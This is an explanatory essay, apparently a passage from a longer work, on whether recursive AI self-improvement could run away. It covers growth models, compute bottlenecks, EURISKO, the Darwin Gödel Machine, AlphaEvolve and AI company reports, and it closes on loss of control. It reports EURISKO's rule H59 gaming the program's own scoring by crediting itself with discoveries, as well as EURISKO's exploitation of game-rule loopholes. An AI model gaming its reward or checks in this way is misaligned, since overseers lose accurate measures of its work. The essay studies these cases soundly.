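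Max More, whose doubts Yudkowsky had tried to answer, accepted that faster hardware would give a human-level AI weak superhumanity, but he saw no quick route from there to a better kind of mind. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not produced a higher level. One fast AI can do the thinking of many people, but a community of researchers can do much the same by dividing up the work. A fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for results, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," and he thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

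Yudkowsky's reply that people don't wire their own brains is a good answer to the comparison with cognitive scientists. The point about waiting for experiments has held up better, and economists now try to measure how much that waiting matters.

Vinge noted in his reply to More that most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it. The other commentators had said little in support of doubts about human-level AI, so he made the case himself. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it was obvious all along that no singularity could happen. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of its hardware's speed, memory and bandwidth. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware therefore adds only the same fixed amount to what software can do. In this scenario, teams that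 attempt anything more ambitious fail, and the year-2000 date bug is only the first famous case.

Vinge did not claim this was true, and he admitted he had no measure of a software system's effectiveness. He said he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept to deterministic software engineering, but would expect the singularity if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods. Developers have since made that turn. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out their rules. This favours Vinge's forecast somewhat, though trained systems can also suffer from diminishing returns to hardware.

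### Adding difficulty to the growth equation

Economists have a standard way to describe problems that get harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With *A* for the level of technology and *L* for research effort, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

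The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly problems get harder as *A* grows. If β is 0, the same researchers take the same time for every doubling of *A*. If β is 1, each doubling takes them twice as long as the last.

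For a model of self-improvement, let *A* stand for the ability of machines that do all the research, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of ability is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the growth equation for Yudkowsky's model again, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if λ is smaller. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes two years.

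| | β = 1.5 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd doubling | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 3rd doubling | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10th doubling | 45 years | 32 days |
| Time to reach 1,024 times | 150 years | 6.6 years |
| Infinite after | never | 6.8 years |

Problems get harder in both columns. With β at 0.5, researchers of constant ability would need 41% more time for each doubling than for the one before. The process still runs away, because the researchers' ability doubles too. So Hanson has to show that the problems get harder faster than the researchers improve, not just that the easy improvements come first.

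*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the *returns to research*, *r*, as the ratio λ/β. This is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research ability doubles once. It is the growth factor *k* measured in doublings, and the threshold is again 1. In the column where β is 1.5, *r* is 0.67, and in the column where β is 0.5, *r* is 2.

Hanson's one-time jump also fits this model. If people double their research ability once and never again, progress speeds up for a while and then slows as the problems get harder. Technology ends up $2^r$ times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a jump in level, as Hanson thought. A runaway requires the jump to cause a further rise in research ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that every gain is in a sense one-time, since nobody can invent the steam engine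 twice. He sees no good reason to expect the supply of new gains to end at the human level.

### What the chip industry shows

A more recent critic, Thorstad (2024), argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problem and not the researcher, so it would remain if AI replaced people. As one example, he notes that US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He also cites a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

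Thorstad argues that even a slow decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But ability also compounds over those rounds, so we have to compare the two. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives about 21.5 doublings. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so companies needed 18 times the effort to keep up that pace, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an *r* of about 5. On the figures Thorstad cites, chip design got harder far too slowly to prevent a runaway.

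Yudkowsky had similarly observed, without quantifying it, that Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially but more slowly than the computing power it produced. He expects faster engineers to speed up Moore's law. He also argues that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved the exponential progress they did. This does not hold as a general rule, because an industry with an *r* of 0.5 can still improve exponentially if its research effort grows twice as fast as its results. In the chip industry, however, effort grew much more slowly than results.

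Chip progress under Moore's law stayed steady rather than running away because the researchers did not improve along with their chips. The engineers in Hanson's example had far better computers than their predecessors, but people still did the part of the work that set the pace. This steady progress is therefore evidence that better chips did little to speed up chip research, and only weak evidence that the research became too hard.

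The value of 5 is also an average over the past. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. As an industry approaches a physical limit, β rises, and eventually no amount of research ability produces another doubling.

### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

Even with a high *r* for chips, machines can run away only if better chips make them better researchers. Murphy's Counterpoint questions whether they would, and Yudkowsky calls a similar possibility an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that an amount of thinking *w* improves a program by only log₁₀(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the program gains 3 units. Reinvesting those raises the gain to log₁₀(1,003), or 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.

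Self-improvement can still accelerate when the effectiveness of software, *E*, is only the logarithm of hardware. If hardware's growth rate is proportional to *E*, then *dE/dt* = *cE*, and effectiveness grows exponentially despite the Counterpoint. The process eventually slows only if hardware problems also get harder. It does slow for any constant β above 0, because the difficulty then rises as a power of the hardware while effectiveness rises only as its logarithm.

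Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. Anyone who says that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in that time needs to explain what kind of intelligence this is and why it would make them better at designing AI.

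That is a fair challenge, but whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess programmers use Elo ratings, where the same gap in rating always means the same odds of winning. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent. People could call this progress linear or exponential, but neither label would help them predict how much better the program had become at research.

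Programs can also improve without more hardware. Yudkowsky gives Deep Blue a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about 500 points higher with a fifth of the computing power. A self-improving AI could look for similar gains on the same hardware.

Yudkowsky's other main evidence is human evolution. Human brains have roughly four times the cortex of chimpanzee brains, and humans seem to get far more than four times the practical results. But humans are much more numerous and can share what they learn through language, which may account for much of the difference. Yudkowsky discusses this objection at length and doesn't claim to have measured the return on a better brain. He also warns against choosing one historical curve, such as economic growth or evolution, as the pattern for AI, because different kinds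 of investment have brought very different returns.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the stronger claim in 2010 that a more intelligent system is always better at designing intelligent systems, and by at least the same proportion. According to Thorstad, Chalmers supported this by arguing that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet his work led to the computer while the average person's would have led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this shows what happened at one very early moment, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and he is right that one example can't show what always happens. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

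Thorstad also gives a good example of how projecting fast growth forward can go wrong. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

### Waiting for experiments

More's point that fast minds still have to wait for experiments is one case of a broader problem. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that production needs many inputs, and that the input slowest to improve limits the rest. If power stations made electricity almost free, the economy would gain little in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for transporting the electricity. For the whole economy to grow explosively, a technology would have to improve almost every form of capital. Hanson thought no single invention was likely to do this,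 but that all new technologies might together bring much faster growth in roughly a century and a half.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a computer program. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster.

Testing ideas could limit how much automation speeds up AI research, because researchers test them by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other work apart from the final training runs. Millions of automated researchers might come up with ideas much faster than anyone could test them.

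Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, researchers and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. If computing power stays fixed, extra researchers help only up to a limit when σ is between 0 and 1, and without limit when it is above 1.

The height of the ceiling depends strongly on σ. Suppose research effort follows the standard formula with constant σ, labour and computing power start with equal weight, and the supply of AI researchers becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed.

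| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.61 | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 30 times |
| above 1 | unlimited |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central value of 0.61 for AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. The paper notes that such models draw on estimates of how capital and labour replace each other across the whole economy. Those estimates may be a poor guide to an AI laboratory.

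*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives a more direct estimate, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes, so a lack of computing power need not stop a runaway. An alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and gives a σ of about 0. The same data therefore support either answer, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. In later work with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu describe these findings as inconclusive.

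Researchers may also find ways around the limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several, including better predictions from small experiments, software that makes experiments cheaper, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments at all. More's fast minds would still have to wait for results, but they could choose to run only the most worthwhile experiments.

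### Returns to AI research

A self-improving AI can start by improving its own software, so the returns to software research matter more than those to chip research. *GATE* starts from a λ of about 0.4, which a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues found for the programmers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. At that value, doubling the number of programmers speeds up progress by only about a third. *GATE* then multiplies λ by 0.35, because it assumes that labour grows less than proportionally with spending. The result is 0.14, which means that doubling spending speeds up progress by about 10%.

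These numbers fit Hanson's 1998 remark that twice as many people working on computers would probably not halve the doubling time. But they come from adding researchers, which differs from making each researcher faster. Yudkowsky stresses that many discoveries must come in sequence, because each depends on the last. Extra people can't shorten such a sequence much, whereas someone who thinks twice as fast can do the thinking in half the time. λ may therefore be higher for faster minds than for larger teams, except where both have to wait for the same experiments.

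A low λ doesn't settle the matter, since *r* also depends on β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the study by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed on software, and concludes that returns may be high enough for a runaway, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

If progress and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of effort. In the central values of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research labour grows 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07, just above the threshold. The ends of the paper's ranges give values from about 0.4 to 3.2, which include both progress that clearly slows down and a fast runaway.

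Even this wide range may be misleading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the data come from years when laboratories were also rapidly buying computing power. Some advances that look like better software may have worked only because of the extra hardware. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones. If computing power stopped growing, the measured *r* might fall.

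The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how improvements get harder in practice. The Decoder, a news site, reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, the whole speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time.

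AI agents had contributed little to the speedrun by then. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. They start from the common observation that agents contribute to research but take only the low-hanging fruit. An agent that quickly finds many easy gains may look like the start of a runaway, then stop making progress when those gains run out.

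### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these questions into a single test. They ask whether AI progress could go on accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. For this to happen, the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{effect of AI capability on research} \times \text{effect of software on AI capability}$$

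They set the returns to research at 1, because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software and the effort to improve it both roughly triple each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Past results suggest that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

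At 9% a point, a gain of 4.5 points makes research about 1.5 times as productive. With returns of 1, software eventually becomes a further 1.5 times as efficient. The first doubling therefore leads to about 0.6 of another, so *k* is 0.6. This is below the threshold, but it still amplifies gains substantially. The further doublings add up to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.22 and so on, so one doubling from outside the loop becomes about two and a half in total.

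The result is sensitive to the assumption that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of this rate, and the table shows the result of their calculation for each one, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Growth factor *k* | Gain per point needed for *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.2 | 42% |
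| 2.5 times (largest training runs) | 0.5 | 18% |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 0.7 | 13% |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the loop is already past the threshold. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, because laboratories are using far more computing power to run AI on their own research. That would lower the returns and bring *k* back down. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say its most uncertain part is the effect of AI capability on research.

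Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening. They think the 9% figure has been rising, so they don't rule out the feedback becoming self-sustaining in the near future. This result is much weaker than Yudkowsky's 1996 model predicted, but it is a poor basis for concluding that Hanson or More was right.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce its cost to zero, training still costs half as much as before, and progress stops there until they learn to improve the other process. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, without becoming equally good at other work. Software would then improve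 faster and faster while most of the economy changed little, which would look more like More's surge than Vinge's singularity.

Computing power could also grow, contrary to the assumption that it is fixed. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can help to sustain acceleration even where software research alone can't, though they expect the loop to be slower. Its speed depends partly on how quickly people can build chip factories and power stations.

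## What have self-improving programs done so far?

People use "self-improvement" to mean three things: a program editing itself, an AI helping people build its successor, and machines designing, building and testing their successors without people. The third is called a *closed loop*. Programs that edit themselves are more than forty years old, and AI companies now use their current models to help build the next ones. Yudkowsky assumed a closed loop in his countdown, but nobody has demonstrated one.

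### EURISKO

In 1998, Yudkowsky counted EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat at Stanford, among AI's few big successes. Lenat had earlier written AM, which discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. AM stalled because its *heuristics*, the rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, stayed the same while its concepts grew longer and more complicated. Lenat designed EURISKO to solve this by treating the heuristics as another subject to explore. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reports that this proved much harder than he had expected.

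The difficulty lay in how Lenat had written the rules. Each had a condition and an action, and either could run to more than a page of code. Arbitrary changes to a page of code almost always ruin it. Over six years he split the rules into many small labelled parts, called slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes then produced usable rules much more often. EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven rules it found.

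In one of Lenat's examples, EURISKO revised its own rules. A rule called H12 had often succeeded, and another rule was to generalise anything that often succeeded. EURISKO therefore made a more general version of H12 by changing an AND in its preliminary test to an OR. The new version passed that test much more often but was relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a rule's conditions, and another was never to generalise a preliminary test. Most of these rules were probably too broad, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

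This is literally recursive self-improvement, because the program got better at making rules. But the gain was tiny, since EURISKO had only learned to avoid one kind of mistake.

Lenat gave EURISKO fifty rules for elementary mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, including 11 valuable new rules and 7 new kinds of slot. He describes no further rules that came from those eleven. He also admits that EURISKO found no powerful new rules specific to elementary mathematics, perhaps because so many great minds had already explored the subject.

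EURISKO could also edit its own program, with worse results. Lenat had stored its control procedure in a form it could rewrite, but he reports that rewriting it "always resulted in bugs". Elsewhere in its code, EURISKO tried replacing a slow test for equality with a faster one, which occasionally helped but usually caused bugs too. Lenat compared a large program to an object in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random push will upset. EURISKO could therefore improve its rules of thumb but not the code that applied them, and Yudkowsky's seed AI would have to improve both.

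### Winning by loopholes

EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, worked out which differences had decided the outcomes, and turned these into rules for designing the next fleet. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships and destroyed the entire enemy fleet. It won the national tournament in 1981, and after the organisers changed the rules, a very different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

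A journalist's account for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, describes the program as testing ideas by natural selection. Lenat said he did some of the selecting himself. Every 12 hours or so of computing time, he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

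He also acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game instead of principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

One of EURISKO's rules, H59, exploited the program's own scoring system. It soon had almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had full access to the program's code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard. Lenat therefore put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. EURISKO had shown by 1983 that a program that improves by raising a score must be unable to change some part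 of the scoring.

Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in fields that people have barely explored and where the program can test its ideas by simulation or experiment. The war game met both conditions, as did the design of three-dimensional computer chips. In the chip work, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took about ten times as much computing as the war game.

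Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, drew a less hopeful lesson from the same program. He told Yudkowsky that Lenat himself had come to think researchers had already found most of the large gains, and that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson added that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

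Hanson was right about EURISKO. The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* notes that Lenat's later work based on it seems to have brought no other practical benefit. But the need for many small pieces of knowledge has slowed progress less than Hanson implied, because language models learn them from huge amounts of text and nobody has to enter them by hand.

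### Keeping only the changes that pay

A program that edits itself also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on this problem through the 1990s. In a list of his own work, Schmidhuber (2017) calls his 1987 diploma thesis the first concrete case of recursive self-improvement, though EURISKO was revising its rules about rules several years earlier.

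Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that collects rewards over a single lifetime. Everything about its behaviour that can change is its *policy*. Changing the policy is one of the actions open to the learner, and the policy affects when and how it does this, so the learner can change the way it changes itself. A separate procedure, the *success-story algorithm*, decides which changes last:

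1. Before a change, the learner saves the parts of the policy that it is about to overwrite. It also keeps a record of the time and its total reward so far.
2. At a later check, it calculates its average reward per hour since the latest surviving change. It compares this with the average since the change before that, or since the start of its life if there was no earlier change.
3. If the recent average is higher, the latest change stays for now. If not, the learner restores the saved parts and repeats the test on the previous change.

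Suppose a learner earns 10 points in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. By hour 200 it has 30 points. It has earned 0.2 points an hour since A, compared with 0.15 over its whole life, so it keeps A. It then makes change B, and by hour 300 it has 45 points. It has earned 0.15 points an hour since B but 0.175 since A, so it undoes B. It then tests A again and keeps it, because 0.175 is still higher than the lifetime average of 0.15.

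If *R*(*t*) is the total reward at time *t*, and the surviving changes date from times $t_1$, $t_2$ and so on, every check leaves the learner with a history in which

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots$$

The learner's average reward since each surviving change is higher than its average since the surviving change before it. A change also gets credit for later improvements it made possible, which a short test would miss, but it gets credit for luck too. The learner runs only once, so it can't find out what would have happened without the change.

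In one set of experiments, the policy was a table of probabilities for *Levin search*, a method that tries many possible programs and gives more computing time to the more probable ones. Whenever the search solves a problem, the learner raises the probability of each instruction in the successful program. If there are ten equally likely instructions at each step, and the learner moves the probability of the successful one a tenth of the way towards 1, that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.19 and the others fall to 0.09. A successful program of five instructions becomes about 25 times as likely, so the search would find it again in about a twenty-fifth of the time. A program that has none of those instructions in the same places would take about 1.7 times as long to find. The learner therefore gains a lot if the next problem is similar and loses a little if it isn't, and the success-story algorithm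 undoes the change if the losses outweigh the gains.

Schmidhuber and colleagues reported large reductions in search time over a series of increasingly complex environments, but they did not claim anything like a runaway. They wrote that no method can guarantee that rewards will keep rising in every environment, and they could say nothing general about how fast the learner would improve. The learner could influence when the checks took place, but the checking procedure stayed fixed, like Lenat's protected code.

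In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a *Gödel machine*, which could rewrite any of its own code once it had proved that the rewrite would increase its expected reward. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody could build a workable version until powerful language models arrived. Even with such models, nobody can prove most changes helpful in advance. An extra testing tool, for example, may confuse a program instead of improving it.

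### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment. The program changes itself and is then tested to see whether the change helped. It is a *coding agent*, a language model together with ordinary Python code that gives the model instructions, tools and a way of working. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the model.

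A run starts with one simple agent and lasts for 80 rounds. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent tries ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even those that score poorly, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

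Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing software, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. The agents that did the rewriting all ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
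| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The models had probably seen SWE-bench problems in training. But the original and improved agents used the same model, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the difference in their scores. The improvements also carried over to other models and to a benchmark not used in the run, unlike EURISKO's tricks, which applied only to one war game.

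In a comparison run, the original agent wrote every modification. Better agents appeared but were never used to make further improvements, and progress soon tapered off. Progress continued for longer in the full system, where improved agents made the later changes. This is the most important result for the 1990s argument because it is direct evidence that a program can benefit from improving its own ability to make improvements.

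It is weaker evidence for a runaway. The best agent had learned to view files a few lines at a time, edit by replacing short pieces of text, make several attempts at a task, and have another model choose the best one. Human programmers had already largely worked out these methods. The agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench score others had reproduced, and worse than the best commercial ones. The program started from a simple agent, so it may mostly have been catching up.

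The Polyglot results also show how a small test can exaggerate such gains. On the 50 tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but on the full benchmark it reached only 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. A system that picks the best of many agents on a small test tends to pick agents that scored well partly by luck.

A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and considerable spending on the model. Zhang and colleagues' program could not retrain the model or change the rules for choosing parents or managing the archive. They hope that later versions will retrain the model.

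Other researchers have since loosened some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This resembles Schmidhuber's idea of crediting a change with its later effects. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two further systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

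### AlphaEvolve

Programs can also search for better algorithms without changing themselves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that does this with the company's Gemini language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model makes altered versions of the better ones, an evaluator scores them, and the cycle repeats.

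A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company had deployed algorithms from the system in critical parts of its infrastructure. Savings in computing could help Google train the next Gemini, and a better Gemini could make AlphaEvolve better at finding savings. Google's engineers would still be running this loop of improvement.

People also have to tell AlphaEvolve what counts as an improvement, usually by supplying an evaluator along with a description of the problem and a simple first program. Defining the goal can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months adjusting the goals they gave the system, because they discovered important constraints only after seeing its early results. If they left a constraint out, AlphaEvolve could produce a high-scoring solution they couldn't use, much as EURISKO gave its ships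 two spare crew members.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a fully open system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on one company's secrets.

### What AI companies report

The strongest claims about AI helping to build its successor come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines it can trace to Claude, and some of the remainder comes from other automatic tools, so the true share may be higher.

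In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

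Claude does best when someone has fixed the goal and a computer can check the result. For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs did not become 52 times as fast.

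Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

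Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models to suggest a next step, without showing them what had happened afterwards. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude, which had seen how the work turned out, judged which suggestion was better, so the results depend on the judgement of the same family of models.

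Two announcements in September 2026 went further. Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made this estimate itself, using its own models as raters. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities.

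These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the published report on the model's testing, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with an eightfold rise in code. If writing code had been half the work, doing it eight times faster would make the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

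Outside tests of open-ended research have been less favorable than the companies' own figures. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's models have shown no clear improvement on the company's real research tasks. Two case studies can't settle the question, but like Anthropic's 127 strong choices, they suggest that agents are much better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth finding.

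### How far the loop is from closing

Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that can develop its own successor. It expects that if such a system appeared, the pace of progress would depend entirely on the supply of computing power and how quickly the system found more efficient methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, which is a separate matter from whether people are still involved. Feedback could become self-sustaining while people are still part of the loop, or remain too weak after AI has replaced them.

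Anthropic disputes the view that human judgement will hold progress back, arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. It says researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. So even if models never develop good judgement about research, each person could direct far more of it. That is a good reason to expect research to speed up further while people remain involved, but it doesn't show that AI could keep improving itself without them.

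Human review is already slowing self-improvement at Anthropic. Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it, and the company reports that their review has become a new bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes too, and estimates that doing so from the start would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Human review is a choice rather than a physical limit like a reactor's delayed neutrons, so a company under pressure from its competitors can decide to review less.

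## Why would a more capable machine escape its makers' control?

A machine could improve very quickly and still do what people tell it. Something else must cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, redirect or stop a system that affects them. The 1990s accounts of the runaway often didn't discuss that cause. Thirty years earlier, Good had at least left the question open with the condition that his ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

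People who quote Good often leave out this condition, as Gizmodo points out. They also tend to leave out the first sentence of his paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought people needed this machine to survive, but he did not assume they would control it.

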